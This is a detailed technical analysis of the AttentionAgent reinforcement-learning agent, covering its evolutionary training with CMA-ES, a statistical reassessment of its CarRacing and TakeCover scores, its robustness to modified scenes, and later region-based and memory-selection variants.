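Tang and colleagues describe sorting the patches by importance and keeping the top ten, with the highest-scoring first, and they mention no later reordering. On that description, the first two of the controller's 20 inputs always hold the position of the top-ranked patch, the next two hold that of the second, and so on.

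Pinto notes that a controller could use these slots to tell kinds of things apart, for example if grass always came first and track second, but considers this an extra complication for the agent to learn. AttentionAgent provides some basis for such a signal, since Tang and colleagues found that the patches with the highest importance contained kerb markings in CarRacing and fire in TakeCover, while road borders and wall textures scored lower.

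The structure of the LSTM makes order more important than Pinto's remark suggests. Let $u_s$ and $v_s$ be the row and column of the patch in slot $s$. Before any squashing takes place, the positions enter each gate through a weighted sum,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{10} (\alpha_s u_s + \beta_s v_s),$$

with separate weights $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$ for every slot. A controller that ignored order would in effect need the same two weights in all ten slots. The sum would then depend only on the total of the rows and the total of the columns, which amounts to the average position of the ten patches. Each total can take at most 221 values, so such a controller could receive less than 16 bits per frame, far below the 69 that the choice of patches could carry.

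The average patch position may be enough for some purposes. The agent that steered using noise patches might need little more, because the average column shifts toward the side where more patches fall. But ten patches in the centre can have the same average position as five at each edge, and the controller can tell these arrangements apart within a single frame only by treating the slots differently from one another.

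Using the order can make the controller sensitive to small changes in the image. If two patches at opposite sides of the screen have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in colour can swap their ranks. The same ten patches remain selected, but four of the 20 inputs jump, and the action may change with them. The drawings by Tang and colleagues partly reveal such swaps, because they shade more important patches whiter, but small differences in shade are hard to see. To test how much the evolved controller relies on order, anyone could compare $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$ across the ten slots, or shuffle the slots during play and measure the loss in score. The controller's weights are public, and kachayev's repository includes a copy.

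## Training by evolution, and the scores reached

Tang, Nguyen and Ha found all 3,667 of the agent's parameters by evolution, without computing derivatives. They had little choice, because the step that selects ten patches isn't differentiable, so the usual gradient-based training doesn't work.

### Why gradients fail at the cut

A gradient method estimates how the result would change if each weight moved by a tiny amount, then moves every weight in the direction that improves the result. A tiny change to the selector's weights nearly always leaves its output the same. In the four-patch example with K = 2, the selector chose the first and second patches. Raising the third patch's query from 0 to 0.01 shifts all the scores slightly, but the selector still chooses the same two patches and the controller receives the same coordinates. The selection changes only when the query reaches about 1.84,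 where the third patch overtakes the second and two of the controller's inputs switch from the second patch's coordinates to the third's.

As the query varies, the controller's input stays constant and then jumps, so its slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients layer by layer, would therefore give the selector's weights a gradient of zero, and they would never change. Tang and colleagues add that a gradient method would also rule out choices of the feature $f(k)$ that involve discrete steps.

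CarRacing itself is a second obstacle to gradient-based training, because its rendering engine supplies no derivatives. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, wanted derivatives of the score to search for tracks on which an agent fails, and had to fit an approximate model of the score to get them.

The score is more sensitive to the selector's weights over a whole game than in a single frame. A CarRacing episode has up to 1,000 frames with 529 patches each, so even a small change in the weights is likely to swap a selected patch in at least one frame, which slightly changes the car's path. Averaged over many episodes, the score rises and falls with the weights. A search that takes finite steps can detect this even though the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

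### CMA-ES step by step

CMA-ES treats the agent's weights as one point in a space of 3,667 dimensions and searches that space with a cloud of candidate points. The cloud has a centre $m$, an overall step size $\sigma$, and a covariance matrix $C$, which records how much each weight varies and which weights vary together. Each round, or generation, goes as follows.

1. Sample $\lambda$ candidates from a normal distribution around the centre, $\theta_i = m + \sigma z_i$, where $z_i$ has covariance $C$.
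2. Let every candidate play several episodes and take its average score as its fitness.
3. Rank the candidates by fitness.
4. Move the centre to a weighted average of the better candidates, usually the top half, with the largest weights $w_i$ for the highest ranks: $m' = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_{(i)}$.
5. Pull the covariance matrix towards the directions in which the better candidates lay from the old centre,

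$$C' = (1-c)\,C + c \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(\theta_{(i)}-m)(\theta_{(i)}-m)^{\mathsf T}}{\sigma^2}.$$

The full algorithm also tracks the recent path of the centre. It increases the step size when successive moves point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out. The updates use only the ranking of the candidates, so it makes no difference whether the best one won by 1 point or by 300.

The covariance matrix seems well suited to an agent made of a selector and a controller, because each part is useful only if the other fits it, and the matrix lets the search adjust them together. If the better candidates tend to combine a higher value of some selector weight with a lower value of some controller weight, the matrix acquires a negative entry for that pair, and the two weights then tend to vary in opposite directions in later candidates.

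### What 3,667 parameters make affordable

A covariance matrix has one entry for each pair of parameters. For AttentionAgent that makes 13.4 million entries, or about 108 megabytes at 8 bytes each, which fits in any laptop's memory. The gradient-trained network that Tang and colleagues used for comparison has 445,955 parameters, and its matrix would take 1.6 terabytes. The program also has to factorise the matrix to draw samples. That work grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so the larger network would need about 1.8 million times as much computation.

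Learning the matrix is harder than storing it. Under the usual default formula, the fraction $c$ of the matrix replaced each generation shrinks with the square of the number of parameters. With 3,667 parameters and a population of 256, $c$ is about 0.00001, so 2,000 generations replace only about 2% of the original matrix. The cloud stays close to its initial sphere, except in directions in which the centre keeps moving, so most of the progress must come from moving the centre and adjusting the step size. A simpler evolution strategy without the matrix might have done about as well. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that other evolution strategies or genetic algorithms could train the agent, and say they chose CMA-ES because it had performed stably on other tasks.

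Pinto found that the search tends to get stuck. Once the controller has adapted to one attention strategy, changing the selector usually lowers the score, even if the change could lead to something better later. Pinto suspects that CMA-ES is too greedy for a two-part agent and suggests differential evolution, which could develop several strategies in parallel. The nearly fixed covariance matrix may contribute to the problem, since it gives the search little ability to change the selector and controller together.

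### Settings and cost

Tang and colleagues trained their agents with pycma, a public implementation of CMA-ES. They used a population of 256 and an initial standard deviation of 0.1 for every weight, and left the other settings at their defaults. A candidate's fitness was its average score over 16 episodes in CarRacing or 5 in TakeCover. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) reused the same training settings for a CarRacing agent with a different input layer.

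One generation of CarRacing takes 4,096 episodes. According to Pinto, the original runs lasted 2,000 generations, or about 8.2 million episodes. Tang and colleagues ran the training on multicore machines in Google's cloud. Their learning curves passed the required score in both games within 1,000 generations and then kept rising.

The fitness values in TakeCover are very noisy. The finished agent's survival time has a standard deviation of 589 steps across episodes, so an average over five episodes has a standard error of about 263. If two candidates with that spread differed by 100 steps in true ability, the worse one would score higher about 39% of the time. Training still works because the new centre averages over many candidates, which cancels much of the noise. Pinto's runs reduced the noise further by deriving the random seeds from the generation number, so that all the candidates in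 a generation faced the same episodes.

### The scores against the baselines

Tang and colleagues compared AttentionAgent with four other agents. The world model of Ha and Schmidhuber also used CMA-ES, but only to train its small controller. With a population of 64 and 16 episodes per candidate, the controller took 1,800 generations to average above 900 in CarRacing. When it received only the compressed image, without the memory of the network that predicts the next frame, its score fell from 906 to 632.

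Two of the baselines come from Risi and Stanley, who evolved all of the world-model architecture's more than four million weights at once. Their genetic algorithm (GA) copies the better networks and mutates the copies at random. It solved CarRacing but not TakeCover. Deep Innovation Protection (DIP) adds a second objective that keeps the population diverse, and with it the same architecture solved TakeCover.

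The last baseline is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular gradient-based method that adjusts a policy in small steps. Tang and colleagues found few published solutions to CarRacing, so they searched online forums and code repositories and used the better of two PPO programs. It was trained with the crash penalty added back, but they scored it by the game's normal rules. They report that PPO did poorly in TakeCover but give no score.

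| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | TakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1125 ± 589 |
| World model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1092 ± 556 |
| GA | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | – |
| DIP | 4,733,485 | – | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | – |
| Needed to solve the game | | 900 | 750 |

Each score is an average over 100 test episodes, and the figure after the ± is the standard deviation across episodes. AttentionAgent has about 1,300 times fewer parameters than the world model and about 120 times fewer than the PPO network. The abstract's claim of "at least 1000x fewer parameters than existing methods" holds for the world model but not for the PPO network.

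Tang and colleagues write that their agent outperformed the existing methods. To check this, divide each standard deviation by $\sqrt{100} = 10$, which gives the standard error of the average. In TakeCover, AttentionAgent leads the world model by 33 steps, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{58.9^2 + 55.6^2} \approx 81.$$

The 33-step lead is only 0.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval of about −126 to +192 steps, so it could easily be noise. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 2,400 episodes per agent. The 301-step lead over DIP is almost four standard errors, so luck in the test episodes is unlikely to explain it.

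CarRacing scores vary much less. The agent leads the world model by 8 points and PPO by 49, and each lead is about three standard errors. Its lead of 11 points over the genetic algorithm is only 1.5 standard errors.

These standard errors cover only the variation between test episodes, and a second training run could produce a better or worse agent. Tang and colleagues also tested the baselines themselves, using the released code and, where available, the trained networks. The world model scored 901 ± 37 in CarRacing and 959 ± 564 in TakeCover, and the genetic algorithm scored 859 ± 79 in CarRacing. Tang and colleagues describe these results as within error bounds of the published ones. That is true if the bounds are standard deviations, but the genetic algorithm's score is about four standard errors below the published 903, so the agents in the two tests were probably not equally good.

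### Independent tests

Sinha and colleagues tested AttentionAgent and the world model on 2 million random CarRacing tracks. AttentionAgent averaged 903 with a standard deviation of 49, and the world model averaged 899 with a standard deviation of 46. With so many episodes, the standard errors are about 0.03, so AttentionAgent's lead is not due to chance, but it is 4 points instead of 8.

AttentionAgent's average was 11 points below the published 914, and its scores varied about three times as much. Rare bad episodes could explain much of both differences, since a test of 100 episodes can easily miss them. Tang and colleagues tested their agents every 10 generations during training. If they picked the agent to report by its test score, some of that score would be luck.

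At these averages, whether an agent counts as having solved CarRacing depends partly on chance. An agent with a true average of 903 and a standard deviation of 49 would pass a 100-episode test about three times in four. The world model, at 899, would pass about two times in five.

Sinha and colleagues were mainly interested in rare, severe failures. AttentionAgent had the higher average score, but it scored below 150 in about 2.5 episodes per 100,000, compared with about 1 for the world model. Both agents failed on tracks where successive checkpoints, the random points from which the game builds the track, differed sharply in angle and in distance from the centre. They did not fail in the same way, however, as AttentionAgent's failures formed two distinct groups and the world model's formed only one.

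Pinto retrained AttentionAgent from scratch with half the population, half the generations and 8 episodes per candidate. In CarRacing this was an eighth of the original budget. Training took 97 hours on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and at that rate the full budget would take about a month. The retrained agent scored 888.7 over 400 test episodes, with a 95% confidence interval of ±5.8, which is below the 900 needed to solve the game. Its best result came at the last test, after 1,000 generations, so longer training might have taken it past 900.

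In TakeCover, the retrained agent survived 959 ± 59 steps (95% interval), well above the required 750. That is 166 steps below the original result, or about 2.5 standard errors. More training might not have closed the gap, because the agent peaked at 700 generations and had not improved by 1,000. The smaller population or an unlucky run could explain the gap. Pinto's results confirm that the method works and that the scores are roughly the right size, but not that AttentionAgent is better than the world model.

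### Gradient routes to hard selection

Evolution is not the only way to train a selector that discards its input. One alternative is to choose the patches at random during training, with higher-scoring patches more likely to be chosen. The probability of a selection $S$ then changes smoothly with the weights, even though the selection itself does not. A policy gradient uses this fact. If $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the reward that the agent normally gets,

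$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla \log p(S)\big].$$

The method makes selections more likely when an unusually high reward follows them, and makes the others less likely. It needs no derivative of the game or of the top-K cut, but its estimates are noisy. In CarRacing, one episode's reward could reflect 10,000 separate patch choices, and the formula does not show which of them helped. Sorokin and colleagues trained their hard-attention Atari agent this way, and it did poorly in Seaquest, as described earlier. However, later agents that move a small glimpse around an image have learned with PPO.

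Cordonnier, Mahendran and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Patch Selection for Image Recognition*, made top-K selection itself differentiable. Their program adds random noise to the patch scores, selects the top K, repeats this 500 times with fresh noise and averages the results. If $s$ is the list of scores, $Z$ is normally distributed noise and $\sigma$ now stands for the size of the noise, the output is

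$$Y_\sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{TopK}(s + \sigma Z)\big].$$

Suppose that K = 1, two patches have scores of 0.50 and 0.48, and $\sigma$ is 0.05. The first patch is always selected without noise, but only about 61% of the time with it. Raising the second score to 0.49 lowers this to about 56%. Because the probability of selection now changes smoothly with the scores, backpropagation has a gradient to follow.

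The drawback is that the network receives a blend of patches during training. Cordonnier and colleagues steadily reduce the noise to zero, at which point the selection becomes an ordinary hard top-K and the selector stops learning. Blended image contents may still be useful, but blended positions would be a problem for AttentionAgent. If the two patches in the example were centred on pixel columns 10 and 80, the controller would receive a column of about 37, where neither patch lies. Training with CMA-ES avoids this because the candidates use the same hard selection as the finished agent.

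Cordonnier and colleagues tested their method on image classification. Their network read speed limits in road photographs of 960 by 1280 pixels with 91.7% accuracy, using 5 of 2,028 candidate patches. The same kind of network applied to the whole image reached 63.0%. In a synthetic task, the network had to report the higher of the numbers on the leftmost and rightmost billiard balls. It scored 93.8% with ten patches, compared with 81.6% for a standard network that processed the whole image.

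Training remained difficult. Some runs came to predict only the most common answer, and in others the selector came to choose the wrong patches with high confidence. On a set of bird photographs, the selector learned to pick watermarks and parts of the background, which helped the network memorise the training images.

Perturbed top-K can train networks with millions of parameters, far more than CMA-ES can handle with a full covariance matrix. In classification, the correct label provides an error to backpropagate through every layer. A game provides only a reward, so even with a differentiable selector, AttentionAgent would still need a policy gradient or something similar for its actions.

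### Evolving what a language model remembers

*An Evolved Universal Transformer Memory* (Cetin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies CMA-ES to a related problem in language models. Yujin Tang, first author of the AttentionAgent paper, was a co-author. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer stores a key and a value for each earlier token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. Cetin and colleagues evolved a small network, called a neural attention memory model (NAMM), to choose which tokens to delete. This choice is discrete, so gradient-based training fails for the same reason as in AttentionAgent.

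The NAMM runs after every 512 new tokens. For each stored token, it takes the column of the attention matrix that records how much later tokens have attended to it. AttentionAgent sums this column to get a patch's importance. The NAMM instead measures how the attention fluctuates over time, at 17 frequencies, and combines these measurements with a running average of earlier ones. A small attention layer turns the result, along with eight numbers that encode the token's age, into a score. The model deletes every token with a score below zero, so the number it keeps can vary with the text, whereas AttentionAgent always keeps ten patches.

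In the attention layer, each token can attend only to newer tokens. This lets the NAMM learn to delete the older copy of a repeated phrase without risking the newer one. AttentionAgent's selector has no such safeguard against duplicates.

Cetin and colleagues evolved the network on top of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that they left unchanged. All the model's layers share the network, so it has only about 4,000 parameters, close to AttentionAgent's 3,667. They used a population of 32 and an initial step size of 0.65, and added three language tasks one at a time, over 300, 250 and 120 generations. A candidate's fitness was the language model's score with that candidate relative to its score with the full cache.

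On LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks, Cetin and colleagues report an average improvement of 11% over the full cache, and 7% on the tasks they had not used for training. The cache shrank to 83% of its full size on average. The 11% is an average of the ratios for each task, and nearly all of it comes from two tasks, whose scores rose from 1.48 to 3.04 and from 12.18 to 27.55. Gains and losses on the other 19 roughly cancel out. The plain average score rose only from 28.86 to 29.33. H2O, a hand-designed method that ranks tokens by simple statistics of the attention they receive, scored 28.37 with a smaller cache.

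The gain was much larger on InfiniteBench, whose texts average nearly 200,000 tokens. The NAMM raised the score from 1.05 to 11.00 and shrank the cache to 40% of its original size. The model had failed almost completely on these tasks without the NAMM, and it still performed poorly with it.

Because the NAMM's only inputs are attention values and token ages, Cetin and colleagues could attach it to other models without further training. The score fell by about 1% with the larger Llama 3 70B, rose by about 1% with a model that answers questions about videos, and rose by 9% with a transformer that controls simulated walking robots. The video model's cache also shrank to 72% of its full size. They suggest that the robot controller benefits from removing its earlier mistakes from the cache, because it might otherwise repeat them.

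A list of the surviving tokens would describe the model's input less completely than AttentionAgent's ten patches describe its controller's input. Different layers keep different tokens, and some early-middle layers keep more tokens, and older ones, than the rest. Some of a deleted token's content may also remain, because later tokens could attend to it before its deletion and store some of that content in their keys and values.

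## What the agents select, and how they cope with changed scenes

The controller receives ten positions and must use them to drive or dodge, so its performance depends heavily on what usually lies at those positions.

### Where the patches fall

In CarRacing, most of the selected patches lie along the border of the road, and they shift to a bend before the car starts to turn. In TakeCover, the selected patches fall on fireballs and monsters, on the wall when the player nears a corner of the room, and on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the face in the middle. Tang and colleagues show these patterns in screenshots and videos but do not count how often each feature appears in the ten selected patches.

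The selected patches shift towards a bend because it looks different from a straight stretch, probably due to the red and white kerb markings. The shift looks like planning ahead, but the selector cannot plan, because it ranks the patches of a single frame without any signal from the controller. The patches would move in the same way if the car were about to miss the turn.

Most of the patches in CarRacing also fall on the left side of the road. Tang and colleagues think this makes sense, since the track is a closed loop and the car always drives round it counterclockwise. The selector's scores do not use position, but patches with grass on the left and road on the right can score higher if its colour templates weight the two halves of a patch differently. Flipping every frame left to right and reversing the steering would test this explanation. The patches should then move to the outer border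 of the track, and the game score should fall.

It is harder to explain why the agent selects the face in TakeCover. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses it as a reference point for judging distances, but they did not test this, and none of their later changes to the game altered the panel that contains it. One test would be to shift only the face's coordinates in the controller's input during play. If the controller measures distances from that point, the player should then dodge at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

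### Importance scores over 20 episodes

A few screenshots may not be typical, so Tang and colleagues also collected patch importance scores from 20 test episodes and plotted the top 5% as histograms. The histograms looked much the same in every episode, although the tracks and monsters differed. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's behaviour is coherent and stable, but the similarity is weak evidence for that. The selector applies one formula to every frame, and the frames of one game contain roughly the same mix of colours, so even a selector that picked useless patches would produce similar histograms.

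The example patches sampled from different score ranges are more informative, because they show that the selector separates eye-catching patches from blank ones. Kerb markings and fire score highest, and road borders and wall textures appear around the 5% mark. Patches with scores near zero are mostly featureless, such as open grass.

However, the histograms include patches that the controller does not receive. Five per cent of 529 patches is about 26 per frame, and the agent keeps only ten. At least 62% of the scores in the histograms therefore belong to patches that the agent discarded, and a typical patch at the 5% mark would not have been selected. The agent presumably selects road borders in frames where few kerb markings outrank them.

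In a caption in the web edition, Tang and colleagues describe the top CarRacing patches differently, writing that the most important ones are near the vehicle. Pinto points out that the car always appears at the same place on the screen. A selected patch that contained only the car would therefore have the same coordinates in every frame and give the controller no information for steering.

### Six changes without retraining

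Tang and colleagues next changed the look of both games and tested the finished agents without further training. They allowed only changes that left the task intact and hid no critical information.

One modified version of CarRacing changed the colours of the road and grass. At the start of each episode, it drew two random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, then added one to the road's red, green and blue values and the other to the grass's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another version had black bars down both sides of the game window. Each bar was 75 pixels wide in a 1,000-pixel-wide window, which comes to about 7 pixels in the resized image, or the width of one patch. A third version placed a red blob ahead and to the right of the car, where it covered little of the track because the track runs counterclockwise.

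Each modified version of TakeCover had higher walls, a different floor texture, or a blue blob with text on it in the upper part of the screen.

| CarRacing | Original | Colours | Side bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| GA | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
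| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

| TakeCover | Original | Higher walls | Floor texture | Hovering text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 1125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1120 ± 613 | 1035 ± 627 |
| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |

Each score is again an average over 100 episodes, given with its standard deviation. If the agent's true average in the original CarRacing is 914, all three losses are about three standard errors or more. If it is 903, the average that Sinha and colleagues found on 2 million tracks, the colour change lowers the score detectably but the bars and the blob do not. In TakeCover, the higher walls cut survival by 191 steps, or 2.3 standard errors, and the other two differences could easily be chance. The agent still survived well beyond the required 750 steps in all three versions, while the world model lasted about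 seven seconds.

Tang and colleagues write that their agent generalises to all the modifications while the baselines fail, but the baselines did not fail when the red blob was added. PPO's score fell by 10 points, the genetic algorithm's by 26 and AttentionAgent's by 16, and these differences are too small to rank the three. Both baselines process the whole image, so an agent does not need a selector to ignore the blob.

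When the colours changed, PPO drove well in many episodes and failed almost completely in many others, depending on the colours. Its scores averaged 505 with a standard deviation of 464. Scores in this game rarely go far outside the range from −100 to 930, so a standard deviation that large is possible only if many scores were near each end of the range.

The colour test was probably a mild one for AttentionAgent. It added the same number $\delta$ to all three colour values of a pixel, which makes the scene brighter or darker but hardly changes its hue. If a template has weights $w_r$, $w_g$ and $w_b$ at that pixel, its output changes by

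$$\delta\,(w_r + w_g + w_b).$$

A template that measures how much greener a pixel is than a grey one has weights that add up to zero, so the change has no effect on it. The published weights would show how close the evolved templates come to a zero sum. A test that turned the grass brown or the road green would be much harder to pass.

### Steady scores and steady selections

Tang and colleagues attribute the results to the narrow input, arguing that the controller cannot be misled by things it never receives. The comparison does not isolate that cause, since the baselines also differ from AttentionAgent in size and, in PPO's case, in training method. The only close comparison is between the world model and the genetic algorithm, which share an architecture but not a training method. The genetic algorithm held up far better with the bars and the blob but worse with changed colours, so the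 training method alone can shift these scores by hundreds of points.

The choice of changes also favours the agent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the modifications "are catered to attention-based methods". They did not alter the objects that matter, and they expect that their agent might do as badly as other methods, or worse, if those objects changed. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a more balanced perturbation test for Breakout, recolouring the bricks in one condition and the score display and upper wall in another, with a similar number of changed pixels in each. An equivalent test here would recolour the kerb markings or the fireballs and compare the damage with that caused by a blob of the same size.

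An unchanged score in a changed scene would not prove that the selector still picks the same patches, because the controller might also drive adequately with different ones. In kachayev's log, four random selectors paired with the original controller averaged between 212 and 498 points, but two of them reached about 900 in their best episode.

In TakeCover, the score is even weaker evidence. Pinto suspects that the controller relies mainly on rhythmic movement. If so, a new floor texture would make no difference to it, wherever the patches fell. The score of 1120 ± 613 with the new floor texture is as consistent with that explanation as with a selector that keeps finding the fireballs.

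Comparing the selected patches directly would answer the question. The blob, the bars and the text are overlays, so a program could render each frame with and without them, run the selector on both versions and count how many of the ten patches differ. This requires no new training or assumptions about the controller.

Whether an agent's actions depend on the places it selects has to be tested separately. Mott and colleagues made a saliency map of their agent by blurring one point of the image at a time. The map matched the agent's attention map well and was brightest along the path the agent was about to take. In a baseline without attention, the sensitive areas were the region just in front of the player and the score display. Tang and colleagues report no such measurement, so their case that their agent depends on the patches it selects is based on its architecture and its scores in changed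 scenes.

### A second lane and a moving background

The agent fails when something in the scene competes with the road for its attention. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane parallel to the real one, in a colour with a different blue value, the agent selected patches on the fake lane instead and crossed over to drive on it. They attribute the agent's robustness to attending to the right thing rather than to logical reasoning.

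The controller was unlikely to detect the mistake, because it receives the positions of the selected patches but not their contents. Drawing the patches helps to diagnose this failure, because a person can see them settle on the wrong lane and guess what the car will do next.

The agent failed more completely with moving backgrounds. Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with online videos, one of a cat and one of the fighting game The King of Fighters. With the cat video, the car stopped and the selected patches sat on the cat's white belly. With the game video, the patches followed the fight. The agent also failed with still pictures, scoring below zero on all four image backgrounds in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*.

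Tang and colleagues then replaced the grass with uniform random noise. The agent from the ordinary game scored −58 ± 12, equivalent to visiting about 4% of the tiles in 1,000 steps, and its scores varied little between runs. Its selector picked only noise, so the controller received positions unrelated to the borders it had evolved to follow.

The agent can also fail when the scene looks the same as usual. Sinha and colleagues found severe failures on rare tracks that had the usual colours. Replaying those tracks with the selected patches drawn on screen would show whether the selector chose poor patches or the controller misused good ones.

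Tang and Ha released a set of modified CarRacing tasks along with their code, CarRacingExtension, so other researchers can run such tests on their own agents.

### Agents evolved in noise

An agent that Tang and colleagues evolved from scratch in noise could drive without ever selecting the road. With K = 10, it averaged 577 ± 243 points, equivalent to roughly two thirds of the track.

Tang and colleagues thought that a smaller K might force the selector onto the road, so they reduced it to 5 and below. The patches stayed on the noise. They then tried larger values and found that the score rose:

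| K | Score in noise | Share of track visited, roughly | Parameters in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 | 55% | 3,027 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 | 68% | 3,667 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 | 76% | 4,947 |

The last two columns follow from the scoring rule and the shape of the network. The paper reports that K = 30 also helped, but gives no score for it. The scores shown here are the only ones it publishes for values of K other than 10. It describes K as easy to tune, but these results don't show how K affects performance in the ordinary game.

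Why did evolution never find a selector that picks the road? The scoring formula suggests an answer. As described earlier, a patch whose colours are an average of other patches' colours can never outscore them all. The average of several hundred noise patches is an almost flat grey of half brightness. The road is a darker grey, dark enough that Pinto's agent at first merged it with the black instrument strip. A plain road patch is therefore close to a mixture of noise and black. If $a$ is the share of black in the mixture, its importance satisfies, approximately,

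$$s_{\text{road}} \le (1-a)\,\bar{s}_{\text{noise}} + a\,s_{\text{black}},$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{noise}}$ is the average importance of the noise patches. The road patch cannot beat both. Either the black patches of the strip outrank it or the average noise patch does, and there are plenty of each to fill ten places.

Noise also removes the scale from grey to green that lets the selector find the road on ordinary grass. The argument does not cover the red and white kerb markings, which are extreme colours, but those appear only at some bends. If the argument is right, reducing K could not have moved the patches onto plain road, but a selector with Pinto's extra learned step, which can pick out middling values, might succeed. Evolving such a selector in the noise game would be a good test.

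If the selected patches are always noise, the controller can still use them, because the road must be where they are not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the controller learned "a policy to avoid such locations", so the white squares mark places the agent avoids, not its targets. In Tang and Ha's version, mentioned earlier, the controller compares the patch counts on the two sides of the screen.

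The comparison of sides would also explain why a larger K helps. The highest-scoring noise patches are largely determined by chance, so the selected patches are roughly a random sample of the area off the road. If 60% of that area lies to the left of the car, a majority of the sampled patches falls on the left about 68% of the time with five patches, 73% with ten and 81% with twenty, with ties decided by a coin toss. The real figures would differ because overlapping patches are not independent, but more patches give a better estimate of where the road is. The controller's memory could improve the estimate further by combining several frames.

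A larger K also gives the controller more weights, because each added patch brings two more inputs. Some of the gain from 452 to 660 may come from these extra weights, or from luck in individual training runs. Keeping K = 20 but filling ten of the slots with constant values would separate the effect of the controller's size from the effect of the information it receives.

The two accounts of the strategy, that the agent counts the selected patches on each side or that it avoids the places they mark, are both guesses from watching it drive. They could be tested by changing the position the controller receives for one selected patch from the far left of the screen to the left edge of the road. This leaves the count on each side unchanged but brings a place to avoid much closer to the car. If the car steers away, the agent is avoiding places, and if it holds its course, the agent is more likely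 to be counting.

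## Selecting regions, navigating mazes and moving a glimpse

AttentionAgent cuts every frame into identical squares and reads all of them before it selects any. Later designs each change one part of this arrangement. Pinto replaced the squares with regions of uniform colour. In *Towards self-attention based visual navigation in the real world*, Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues kept the squares but moved the agent into three-dimensional mazes. In *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Querido, Sardinha and Melo (2023) built an agent that must choose where to look before it sees what is there.

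### From squares to regions

A 7-pixel square often holds only a piece of an object. Pinto's agent works with proto-objects, which in vision research are areas with shared visual features that the viewer has not yet recognised as objects. It processes each frame in five steps.

1. Three small filters compute weighted mixtures of each pixel's red, green and blue values, and the agent adds these mixtures to the original values.
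2. It rounds each of the three results to one bit, which leaves at most 2³ = 8 colours.
3. It joins touching pixels of the same colour into regions and ignores any region only one pixel wide or tall.
4. It describes each region by 11 numbers: three for the rounded colour, two for the centre of mass, one for the area, three for the width, height and area of the bounding box, one for the box's aspect ratio, and one for the ratio of the box's area to the region's.
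5. It scores the regions by self-attention and passes the centre of mass of the top one (K = 1) to the controller.

Rounding makes the search harder because most small changes to a filter have no effect on the regions, while others suddenly redraw them. Pinto added the original colours back in the first step so that evolution could start from a usable set of regions.

A CarRacing frame contains 12.6 regions on average and a TakeCover frame 10.7, so the selector makes fewer than 200 comparisons in a typical frame instead of 279,841. The whole agent is 62% smaller than AttentionAgent:

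| Part | AttentionAgent | Region agent |
|---|---|---|
| Colour filters | 0 | 12 |
| Selector | 1,184 | 63 |
| LSTM | 2,432 | 1,280 |
| Output layer | 51 | 51 |
| **Total** | **3,667** | **1,406** |

About half of the saving comes from passing the controller one position instead of ten, which cuts its inputs from 20 to 2 and doesn't depend on using regions.

### Steering by a single point

In CarRacing, the evolved agent selects the smaller of the grass areas beside the road, which usually lies on the side towards which the car must turn. The controller receives the average row and column of that area's pixels. For a region $R$ with $|R|$ pixels,

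$$(\bar r, \bar c) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(r,c)\in R} (r,c).$$

Suppose the road runs straight up the screen for $h$ pixels and then turns left out of the frame. It encloses a rectangle of grass on the left, $h$ pixels tall and perhaps 40 wide, while the rest of the grass forms one large area above and to the right. The rectangle's centre is 20 pixels from its left edge and $h/2$ pixels above its base. The centre's column therefore shows that the bend goes left, and its row shows how far away the bend is. As the car approaches and $h$ shrinks from 60 to 20, the centre sinks from 30 pixels above the base to 10.

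The same principle applies to real, curved bends. A region's centre is the average position of all its pixels, so this one point can reflect the whole length of road along the region's edge. It can also shift by a fraction of a pixel, whereas AttentionAgent's positions change in steps of 4 pixels. However, many road shapes share the same centre. On a straight stretch, the two grass areas are nearly equal in size, so the selection might jump from side to side. The controller would then need its memory to steer smoothly.

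This strategy appeared early in evolution and persisted while the regions kept changing. By generation 300, the filters separated the road from the instrument strip, and by generation 800 they also picked out the red kerb markings. Pinto suggests that the markings then helped by voting for the grass next to them. If so, regions the agent does not select help determine which one it selects, and a drawing of the selected region alone would not show their influence.

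### How the region agent scored

Because of limited hardware, Pinto trained the region agent with the same reduced settings as the retrained AttentionAgent. The table gives average scores over 400 test episodes with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | TakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent, retrained | 3,667 | 888.7 ± 5.8 | 959 ± 59 |
| Regions, K = 1 | 1,406 | 910.4 ± 1.3 | 931 ± 57 |
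| Regions, K = 10 | 2,671 | – | 1193 ± 75 |

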